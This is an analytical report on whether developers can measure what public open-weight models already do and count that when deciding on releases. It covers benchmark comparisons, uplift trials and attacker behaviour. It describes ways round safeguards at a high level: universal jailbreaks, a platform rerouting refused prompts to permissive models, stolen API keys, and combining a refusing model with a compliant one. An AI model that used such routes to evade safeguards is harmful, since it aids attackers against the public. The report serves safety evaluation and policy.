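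The rule never took full effect. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply with most of it, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and would rescind it, including the exemption for models less advanced than the best open-weight one. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the department required a licence for two Anthropic models through a directive sent only to that company. A directive that names particular models does not have to include a general test of what other developers have already released.

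## Whether anyone can tell what a public model can already do

A developer that wants to count public models in its release decisions must first find out what they can do. Otherwise, it cannot properly use a competitor clause or the EU Code of Practice's exemption for models weaker than a downloadable one.

Most comparisons use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark measures what a model does by itself, so measuring uplift requires trials with human participants.

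In July 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, compared an open-weight model with leading closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The comparison, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), is unusually well documented. The Chinese company Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 in June.

### Why scores from two developers seldom match

Z.ai had announced that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. CAISI tested it on a software benchmark of its own and found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. Z.ai and CAISI can both be honest, because the size of a gap depends heavily on the tasks. The table shows some of CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 and for Claude Mythos Preview, a closed Anthropic model.

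| Benchmark | Task | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 | Advanced school mathematics | 97.8% | 95.0% | −2.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported faults in real software | 75.3% | 89.6% | 14.3 |
| CTF-Archive | Security puzzles | 39.3% | 65.6% | 26.3 |
| ExploitBench | Turning a known flaw into an attack | 21.4% | 57.2% | 35.8 |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | 41.7% | 80.1% | 38.4 |

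The mathematics test is too easy to separate the models, and GLM-5.2's small lead is within the margin of error. PortBench is the only private test in the table, so no developer could have tuned a model to it. That may explain part of the wide gap on PortBench, although it is also harder than SWE-bench Verified. A developer that wanted to show its new model added nothing to public ones could pick the first row and report it truthfully.

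Two testers can also get different scores for the same model on the same benchmark. CAISI's results on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', which CAISI attributes to differences in instructions, scaffolding and budget. On the mathematics tests, scores were 5–10% lower unless CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that told the model how to format its answers. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* describes a test by the security firm Graphistry in which scaffolding also made a difference. GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 security puzzles and tied some set-ups that used closed models, but Claude Opus solved 35 when it ran inside Graphistry's own software.

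These differences make it unsafe to subtract one company's published score from another's. OpenAI reported 100% for GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench. CAISI rebuilt the benchmark in its own testing software, stopped each attempt after 300 messages, and counted how many of 16 attack stages a model reached on each of 41 flaws. Unless OpenAI scored Astra the same way, with a similar limit, the gap between Astra's 100% and CAISI's 21.4% for GLM-5.2 has no clear meaning.

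Anyone testing an open-weight model also has to decide which copy to run. Hosting companies often compress a model to make it cheaper to serve, which can weaken it. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that people with private benchmarks may run Chinese models through outside hosts to keep their questions secret, and that poor hosting could then exaggerate how far behind those models are. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers. It chose a compressed version because Z.ai itself seems to serve that one, and checked its set-up by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores.

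Giving each model the same token budget can also make a comparison unequal. Testers usually limit attempts by tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, but attackers pay in money, and the price of a token varies between models. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July 2026 that a simulated attack of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make 71 with DeepSeek's model. If each had an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 76% (1 − 0.98⁷¹). But if the model always got stuck at the same step, the extra attempts wouldn't help. Testers can't distinguish these cases if they use equal token limits and only a few attempts.

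### Refusals that look like inability

A model that refuses a task gets the same score as one that cannot do it, unless the tester separates the two. SaferAI, an AI safety nonprofit, ran into this problem when it evaluated GLM-5.2. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, relaying TechCrunch's reporting, SaferAI placed the model only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks (dual-use work can serve both research and weapons), but Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it.

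SaferAI therefore lacked a complete cyber score for Opus 4.7. Any estimate of how far GLM-5.2 trails it in cyber capability must rely on part of the benchmark or on other evidence. If SaferAI had counted each refusal as a failure, Opus 4.7 could have scored below GLM-5.2, and a developer using a moving baseline might have concluded that Opus 4.7 added no cyber capability beyond what people could already download.

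CAISI got around this by testing versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without the filters that normally surround them, which SaferAI apparently could not do. It left in place the refusals that developers train into the models, so its scores may still understate what some of them can do.

How often a model refuses also depends on how the tester words the request. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 30 cyber requests with an openly malicious purpose, and it refused most of them. It refused none of 10 tasks in which it had to build attacks on known flaws but was given no such purpose. A difference in wording could explain why SaferAI saw no refusals. Retrying can also overcome a refusal. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks at first but complied after the testers tried a few more times.

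In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer tried to separate refusal from inability when assessing its own model for release. The developer compared Beam with twelve open models, including GLM-5.2, and gave each model three attempts at every task. On three of the biology tests, another AI model judged whether each response was a refusal, separately from whether the answer was correct. Three others gave credit only for an exact match with the right answer, so a refusal would presumably have counted as a mistake. On some tests, a jury of three AI models graded the answers. All three belong to model families in the comparison, so they may have graded their own answers. The developer concluded that Beam would have a "Limited" effect on each of four risks: biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

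Refusals should not lower the estimate of what an attacker can do with an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the weights can train the refusals away. A closed model needs one score without safeguards, to measure what the model can do, and another with them, to measure what a member of the public can get from it. The case for counting public models depends on the second score, since a novice whose requests Opus 4.7 refuses gains nothing from its abilities. A strong closed model with good safeguards can therefore contribute less to the moving baseline for misuse than a weaker model that anyone can download.

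The second score also varies with the tester's skill. When Far.ai, a nonprofit, tested Grok 4.5 (from xAI) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (from Google), it discovered universal jailbreaks by the hundred, according to The Next Web. These are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many subjects. A tester who knew none of them would rate those models as less useful to attackers than they are.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

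Epoch AI, a research organisation, has measured this lag, as NTIA recommended in 2024. It used its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag is the time between that date and the day in question, and it averaged four months. The average difference in score was 8 points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

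Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, shows how the rule works. Its score of 151.6 was above GPT-5's 150.0 (August 2025) and below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025). By those scores alone, Kimi K2.6 had reached the level of the leading models of five months earlier, just before Gemini 3 Pro came out. All these scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and treated an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch instead required the best estimate of the open model's score to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

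Under the 5% rule, the less precisely Epoch can measure two models, the easier it is for the weaker one to count as having caught up. Poor data would therefore make public models look closer to the leaders than they are. A developer making a safety decision could then cite the short lag as evidence that its new model adds little.

Epoch gives two further reasons why the true lag may be longer. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public tests. Closed developers also do not always release their best models, so those models never enter the index. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though it describes its data as imperfect.

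AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, measured the lag for cyber abilities alone, using two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws, ranging from work a data analyst could do to work that calls for more than ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

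The second kind of test was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 computers. It had 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 through step 11 and then stalled, ending about where Opus 4.5 did. That put it almost seven months behind. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading cyber model. AISI gives these results less weight because it had fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a security skill or because it lost track of a long task.

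The table lists these estimates with others from 2025 and 2026. The two CAISI figures are derived from the release dates of the models that CAISI judged similar to GLM-5.2.

| Tester and period | Ability | Open-weight models | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2023 to October 2025 | General | Best available | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General | Best available | 4 months (6 under the stricter rule) |
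| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI, models released January to September 2025 | Cyber | Leading models | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI and CAISI used different tasks, and both found GLM-5.2's cyber abilities on par with Opus 4.6's, which makes that result more credible than either test alone. The last row, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, uses Epoch's own cyber index rather than AISI's tasks, so it does not show that the gap widened again after July.

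CAISI reduced each model's results to a single ability score with a method from educational testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and sets the chance of success at:

*1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))*

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. On the scale CAISI uses for its charts, 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten, which would raise that chance to 91%. Under this formula, two models of almost equal ability should do almost equally well on every task. But Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored 38.1% and 40.7% on ExploitBench and 48.4% and 70.5% on CTF-Archive, so a single ability score for each model cannot describe both results. The finding that GLM-5.2 resembles Opus 4.6 at cyber work is also an average, and GLM-5.2 could be much better or worse than Opus 4.6 at the particular task that a capability threshold describes.

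A lag in months also measures only how old a closed model was when an open one matched it. It does not predict when an open model will match today's best closed model, and AISI warned against using its figure that way. Two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had shown some of the largest jumps in cyber ability since AISI began testing. GLM-5.2 had caught up with the leading models of February, but that result does not predict whether later open models will repeat the April jumps. A four-month lag can mean a small difference in ability or a very large one, depending on how much closed models improved in those months.

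AISI also warned against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results. This matters most for biology, where thresholds such as OpenAI's High level refer explicitly to a baseline. CAISI's assessment found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than US models, but CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the results don't establish what the model can do in biology.

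### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

Within weeks of the April jumps, people were arguing about whether a public model could already do what Mythos Preview could. AISI had found Mythos Preview a step up from earlier leading systems, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GPT-5.5 then became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish, which AISI took as a sign that the gains were not limited to one family of models. Both models were closed, so the first to come close to Mythos Preview was not one that people could download.

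In June, *New Chinese Open-Weight AI Model On Par With Mythos* (Asokan, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched Mythos at finding bugs. Around the same time, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that tests by two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, put the model on a par with leading US models at investigating attacks and discovering flaws. Axios named Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as its rivals, but a model can match those without matching Mythos Preview. eWeek judged that the public results did not prove parity in building attacks or carrying out offensive research from start to finish.

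CAISI's scores from a few weeks later support eWeek. Mythos Preview got 57.2% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 got 21.4%, a difference many times larger than the margin of error. But the scores do not refute the claim about finding bugs, because ExploitBench doesn't require the model to find one. It gives the model a version of Chrome's V8 software that contains a bug, along with the patch that fixes it.

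Tests of bug-finding can also make the search too easy. To learn whether a small public model could have found a famous flaw, a tester may show it only the few lines of code that contain the flaw and ask whether anything is wrong. A model that answers correctly has recognised the flaw, but the test does not show whether it would have looked there among thousands of other places, or whether it would have reported flaws in code that had none.

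False alarms show the difference. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions (self-contained blocks of code) and exactly one is flawed. The figures for the two models are invented.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of flagging the flawed function | 90% | 80% |
| Chance of flagging a sound function | 5% | 0.01% |
| Expected false alarms in the whole program | About 500 | About 1 |
| Share of alarms that are real | About 0.2% | About 44% |

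If a tester shows each model only the flawed function, A looks better than B. But an attacker who ran A on the whole program would have to check about 500 false alarms to have a 90% chance of finding the flaw, while one who ran B would check one or two alarms. A fair test of discovery must therefore include a lot of sound code and count the work of sorting real flaws from false alarms.

Still, some attackers do start with a flaw that has already been identified. When a software company publishes the code of a security fix before users receive the update, anyone can see which lines changed. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, had turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An open-weight model therefore already offers serious help with that kind of attack, and a developer using a moving baseline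 could count that help. But this evidence doesn't show that a public model matches a new one at discovering unknown flaws, which Astra did in OpenAI's tests.

### What a fair comparison would require, and who could run it

A fair comparison would use tasks that the developers have not seen and that match the threat in the capability threshold. The tasks would have to be hard enough that neither model comes near full marks. The tester would record refusals separately and report the cost in money as well as the number of tokens used. Each model would run with the settings and tools that suit it best, because a shared set-up can favour one model.

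Getting the best performance out of a model takes a lot of resources, and testers rarely divide them equally between models. AISI made no special effort to do this for the open-weight models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. For a developer making a release decision, underestimating public models is the cautious error, because it exaggerates what the new model adds. Putting too little effort into testing the new model has the opposite effect.

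Open-weight models also keep changing after release. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 better at coding and at long, independent tasks solely by training GLM-5.2 further, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that by August, two months after GLM-5.2 came out, Z.ai considered the new version so capable at finding and exploiting flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Other groups with enough money and skill could also have trained GLM-5.2 further. A release-day score is therefore the minimum that skilled attackers can get from an open-weight model, though a novice may never get more.

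Developers can do much of this work themselves when the public model is open-weight, since they can download it and test it alongside their own. They have much less access to a competitor's closed model. They can usually pay to use the public version, but its safeguards may stop the test, as Opus 4.7's did for SaferAI. Nonprofits have the same difficulty. Security firms bring practical expertise, but some also sell the tools they test, as Graphistry does.

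Government institutes are in the best position to tell what a public model can already do. CAISI could test closed models from two competing companies with their outer safeguards off, and it ran GLM-5.2 through the same benchmarks. CAISI and AISI have also jointly evaluated Kimi K3, a later Moonshot model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the institutes found Kimi K3 stronger than GLM-5.2 at offensive cyber tasks but far behind the leading US models. Neither institute sells a model, but both belong to governments with an interest in how their countries' companies compare with China's.

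The institutes still depend on companies to give them closed models without filters, and their results can come too late to inform a release decision. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 weeks after the weights were public, so Z.ai could not have used it to decide whether to release the model. A developer of closed models could have waited for the assessment if it wanted to take GLM-5.2's capabilities into account in its own release decision. The White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing the cyber risks of leading models reportedly does not yet cover open ones.

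## What the comparison group may use in studies of misuse

Government institutes can rank models against each other, but capability thresholds for weapons usually depend on whether a novice gets further with a model than without it. Researchers measure this with an uplift trial. They divide volunteers into two groups, usually at random, give one group the model and the other something else, and set both the same task.

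The baseline in a misuse study is what the comparison group may use. If that group has internet search with all AI blocked, the trial measures how much the new model adds to what people could do without recent AI. If the group also has an older public model, the trial measures only what the new model adds to the older one.

Company policies often let whoever designs the trial decide what the comparison group may use. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, notes that many thresholds refer to increases in human ability without specifying whether the people in the comparison group have access to AI. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, calls the right baseline an open question.

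### One result against two baselines

Researchers recruit people who resemble the attackers described in the threshold, usually novices with a little scientific education. They cannot ask participants to make a weapon, so they use safe substitutes, such as writing a plan that experts grade, answering difficult questions on a computer, or doing harmless laboratory work that needs similar skills. They then compare the groups' success rates by subtracting one from the other (the difference) or dividing one by the other (the ratio). Rises from 1% to 2% and from 40% to 80% both give a ratio of 2, but the differences are 1 and 40 percentage points.

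In this invented example, each group has 200 people, and 72 people (36%) in the group with the new model complete a stand-in task. The 95% interval is roughly the range of true differences that fit the data.

| What the comparison group may use | Successes | Increase with the new model | 95% interval | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search without AI | 40 of 200 (20%) | 16 points | 7 to 25 points | 1.8 |
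| Search and an older public model | 64 of 200 (32%) | 4 points | −5 to 13 points | 1.1 |

Both comparisons use the same 72 successes. If the developer's threshold is an increase of 10 points, the model has probably crossed it when the comparison is search alone. When the comparison is the older model, the best estimate is well below the threshold, but the interval still extends above it.

An 80% chance of detecting the smaller increase again requires a much larger trial, with about 2,200 people per group instead of 120.

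### Trials of written plans

In an early trial, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a 2023 language model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the quality of the plans did not differ significantly. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) OpenAI's study of GPT-4, published in early 2024, had 100 participants and an internet-only comparison group, and it also found no statistically significant gain. A trial with 15 teams could have detected only a very large effect, and both studies tested models that are now long out of date.

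Anthropic got a different result when it tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The comparison group had basic internet resources, while others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that each group had 8 to 10 people and that the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The institute listed no such trial for the other six developers it surveyed.

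In its system card for the new models, a report on their safety tests, Anthropic reported scores 2.53 times the comparison group's for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model that it released without ASL-3 protections. If Anthropic had used Sonnet 4 as the baseline, the ratio for Opus 4 would have been about 1.5 (2.53 divided by 1.70) instead of 2.53. All these ratios are rough because each group had so few people.

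Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explained that the company wanted to compare its models with the most easily accessible alternative, which it considered to be the internet. By 2025 free chatbots were just as accessible, so the same reason could equally support a baseline that is updated to include public AI models. An internet-only group suited Anthropic's own threshold, which referred to the online resources of 2023. But as the Frontier Model Forum recorded, the threshold also assumed an attacker with funding and up to a year to work, and two days of planning provide little evidence about what such an attacker could do. The result contributed to Anthropic's precautionary decision to apply ASL-3 protections.

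Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, ran one of the largest trials so far. They tested an unnamed model before its release, with 527 novices who wrote attack plans in all four CBRN fields. Amazon's threshold compares models with "other publicly available research or tools", which could include AI models, but the trial's comparison group had only a traditional search engine.

Some participants planned with search, some planned with the model, and a third group planned with search one day and revised their plans with the model the next. Nobody revised a plan with search alone, so any improvement on the second day could partly reflect the extra time. Gupta and colleagues reduced the effect of this problem by counting uplift as material only if a measure improved significantly, and by at least a tenth of its scale, both for new plans and for revised ones.

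Only the radiological plans met the rule. Amazon then changed the model's training and filters, and in a repeat test the results no longer met the rule. In biology, the researchers found no material uplift, meaning that the results fell short of the rule, though the model may have had some effect. Experts still rated the instruction in 19% of the AI-assisted biology plans as at least expert level. Good instruction from a model is therefore weak evidence of uplift unless researchers also know what people can achieve without the model.

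A written plan can show whether a model helps someone find and organise information. Nobody carries the plan out, so graders have to guess whether it would work.

### From the computer to the laboratory

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The researchers came mainly from Scale AI, a company that tests AI models, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. Access to several models from mid-2025 raised accuracy by roughly 12 percentage points, from about 5% to just over 17%, a ratio of about 3.4. Their headline figure of 4.16 is higher because it compares odds (successes per failure) rather than accuracy.

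The materials given to the comparison group can strongly affect how much AI appears to help. In one task, Zhang and colleagues gave both groups the central scientific paper on the subject. Participants without AI scored 58% on average, and those with AI scored 53%. The researchers suspect that the paper removed most of the models' advantage, although a missing instruction and some refusals also affected the scores. If so, a single well-chosen document helped novices as much as several leading models did.

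Laboratory trials test whether help from an AI model carries over to practical work. Anthropic ran a small trial in 2024, with eight people and basic tasks, and saw no uplift. It noted that everyone did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet, and it helped sponsor a larger study.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that study, the largest of its kind. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices worked alone in a laboratory on five tasks that together stand in for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The study ran for 39 four-hour sessions. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 could use the internet with AI blocked. The preregistered main outcome was completing a core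 sequence of three tasks.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (not significant) |
| Core sequence, estimated from pooled data | – | – | 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) |
| A typical task of this kind, estimated from pooled data | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

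So few people finished the core sequence that one or two more successes would have reversed the result. Hong and colleagues therefore combined the data from all five tasks in a statistical model, which produced the last two rows. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the outcome they had registered, but other versions of the model gave similar overall estimates. The group with AI also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

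Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. "Internet only" is a strong comparison for manual skills because a novice can watch videos of someone doing the work.

### What a wide interval leaves open

A ratio of 1 means AI made no difference, and a ratio of 2 means it doubled the success rate. The interval for a typical task, 0.74 to 2.62, contains both. A developer therefore cannot cite the trial as evidence that AI adds no risk, or as evidence that it crosses a threshold set at double the success rate. Hong and colleagues estimate an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all on such a task, but that doesn't show whether it helps enough to matter.

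The trial's failure to find a significant effect is also weak evidence that there was none. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The interval can still be useful to a developer whose threshold is a number. It would rule out a fivefold increase on a typical task, at least for these models and participants, but not a doubling. A developer that set its threshold at a doubling and applied the precautionary rule would therefore have to treat the threshold as crossed. However, every biological threshold that the Frontier Model Forum reviewed used a word such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material" rather than a number.

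The trial gives no direct evidence about marginal risk over public models, because the comparison group had no access to those models. It also does not cover the models of late 2026. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their results as a worst case, since both the models and people's skill in using them were improving. During the trial itself, the group with AI gained access to GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. Hong and colleagues also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find.

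### Keeping AI out of the comparison group

Researchers find it increasingly hard to arrange a comparison group without AI. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, participants can encounter AI through search engines, which now include it and lead to pages it has written, or use a chatbot after hours.

Such contamination mixes the two baselines. If a quarter of the search-only group in the invented example secretly used the older public model and benefited as much as those allowed to use it, the group's success rate would rise from 20% to 23%, and the measured increase would fall from 16 points to 13. If everyone in the group did so, the increase would fall to 4 points, the figure for the moving baseline. A developer unaware of the contamination would underestimate the total increase in risk.

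Hong and colleagues took the strictest precautions of these trials. They supplied the laptops and phones, blocked chatbots and AI summaries in search results, banned study at home, and let participants read online forums but not post questions. Four of the 76 people in the internet group later admitted to using AI, in at most a quarter of their sessions, and excluding them did not change the conclusions. Zhang and colleagues relied more on trust. They told the comparison group to use a search setting without AI summaries and recorded all use of models on their own platform, but they could not rule out use elsewhere. They argued that most participants on the written tasks had little reason to cheat, because they were paid by the hour with no bonus for good answers.

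People in a comparison group that is barred from using AI may still be used to relying on it. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) assumes that most trials will recruit students who already know AI systems well. Someone who normally asks a chatbot may be worse at searching for information than a novice was in 2023, and if so, taking the chatbot away would exaggerate the uplift. Gupta and colleagues tried to spread experience with AI evenly across their groups, and Hong and colleagues trained all participants to use AI before assigning them to groups. These steps make the groups comparable with each other, but not with the novices of 2021 or 2023 to whom some companies' thresholds refer.

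Another response is to reuse old measurements. In the system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic compared the model's answers to 33 questions about biological weapons with answers that experts had given in the summer of 2024. Opus 4 beat the experts on 17 questions, well below the 27 that would have caused concern. Later changes in search engines cannot affect stored scores, but researchers can reuse them only for the same questions. Anthropic also considered the human grading unreliable.

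Anthropic had no human scores for a test of unusual biological knowledge, so it compared Claude Opus 4 with an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Opus 4 scored 0.45 and Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.41, which Anthropic took as weak evidence against a large gain. It also raised the main argument for a fixed baseline, warning of a "frog-boiling effect" in which gradual changes hide the crossing of a threshold.

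Researchers can also let the comparison group use a public model instead of trying to exclude AI. None of the trials described here did so. A trial with three groups (search alone, search with a public model, and search with the new model) would measure the new model's increase over each of the other two, so readers who disagree about the baseline could use the same data. It would need very large groups to measure the smaller increase. The researchers would also have to decide whether to give participants the public model, which assumes that everyone would switch to it, or leave them to find it. The second option would show how often paid volunteers find and use a public model, which may not be how often people who intend harm would.

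## Whether people who intend harm would use the public model instead

The case for counting public models assumes that people who cannot get help from one model will turn to another. Benchmarks and uplift trials can't show how many would, because they don't measure how people who intend harm behave.

Williams and colleagues give three conditions for misuse risk to stay the same when a developer lowers its safeguards to the level of an equally capable competitor's:

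- Would-be attackers know about the competitor's model.
- They can switch to it with little friction.
- They gain nothing by using the two models together.

Williams and colleagues question whether attackers would know about the existing public model and could easily switch to it. They also think combining models would probably help attackers in some cases. They cite an experiment on combining models, but rely on plausible examples for their doubts about whether attackers would know about the public model and could easily switch.

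### Whether attackers know where to go

An attacker may go to the best-known model rather than the one most likely to help. Developers don't always publish what their models can do, so the attacker may never learn that a less famous one would help. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who used Claude to produce ransomware and then sold it. This case is consistent with unskilled people choosing familiar products, but it doesn't show whether the criminal knew of alternatives.

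Attackers may not need to know which model is least protected, because they can try several. *Guardrails Under Test* reports a pilot study in which Tech Against Terrorism, a counter-terrorism organisation, put harmful requests to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. The models refused about 80% of requests concerning explosives. If the models refused independently of one another, someone who asked three of them would get an answer from at least one about half the time (1 − 0.8³ = 49%). The real figure is probably lower, because developers tend to guard against the same obvious questions.

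An open-weight model may also refuse an attacker's request. Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked with Claude as the safest in the pilot. An attacker would do better with a copy altered to no longer refuse. CBS News found that Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the usual name for such copies, but that number does not show how many people with harmful aims use them.

### What it costs to switch

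Williams and colleagues think that switching is usually easy, but that moving from a closed model to an open-weight one can be difficult. The user may need powerful hardware and some technical skill. Kimi K3, one of the strongest open-weight models of 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many to run on a home computer. *Guardrails Under Test* argues that this obstacle is temporary, because anyone with enough hardware could offer an altered copy as an online service. So how difficult it is for a novice to switch to one of the largest models depends on whether somebody runs such a service.

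Software can switch models for a user. *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (Singh, 2026) describes a request that Anthropic's biological safety classifier blocked in May 2026. The user wanted help with a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading the immune system, and had reached Claude through an intermediary platform that got around Anthropic's regional restrictions. When Claude rejected a prompt, the platform sent it to other models with more permissive safeguards, so a user didn't have to know that those models existed.

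Stolen access can also make a closed model cheaper for attackers than an open-weight one. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes a market in stolen API keys, the credentials that give a customer's software access to a model and link its use to the customer's bill. A thief pays nothing for computing power, and the activity appears to come from the key's owner. One French-speaking activist ran a month-long hacking campaign against European political parties and media entirely on stolen keys. An open-weight model is free to download, but an attacker has to pay for hardware or hosting to run it, which may cost more than a stolen key.

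### What attackers gain by combining models

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) tested whether two models could together produce harmful material that neither would produce alone. Each main pairing combined a leading closed model, which refused almost all the harmful requests, with a weaker open-weight model, which usually complied but often lacked the ability to do what was asked. The table shows some of the success rates. For single models, it gives the better result from the two methods tried.

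| Task | Models | Open-weight model alone | Closed model alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code with a deliberate security flaw | Llama 2 70B and Claude 3 Opus | 3.3% | 0% | 42.7% |
| Code with a deliberate security flaw | Mistral 7B and Claude 3 Opus | 24.3% | 0% | 49.7% |
| Code with a deliberate security flaw | Mixtral 8x7B and Claude 3 Haiku | 25.3% | 3.0% | 24.3% |
| Scripts for hacking | Mixtral 8x7B and Claude 3 Opus | 10.8% | 1.5% | 21.5% |
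| Explicit images in unrealistic settings | Stable Diffusion 1.5 and DALL-E 3 | 2.0% | 0% | 30.0% |

Combining models usually helped, sometimes by a lot, although on the first task combining Mixtral with Claude 3 Haiku did no better than Mixtral alone. In another test, with simulated social-media users, the gain from combining models rose from 5% to 33% when the messages had to manipulate two people at once instead of one.

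With a moving baseline, a correct estimate of marginal risk would compare a world that has only the public model with a world that has both the public model and the new one, because an attacker can combine them. Suppose Llama 2 70B is already public and a developer is considering whether to release Claude 3 Opus. In this experiment, an attacker succeeds 3.3% of the time with Llama 2 70B alone and 42.7% of the time with both, so the release adds 39.4 percentage points. If the developer compared the models separately, Claude 3 Opus would look harmless, because its success rate alone is 0%. The experiment also shows a limit of refusals, since the closed model contributed to the harm without producing anything harmful itself.

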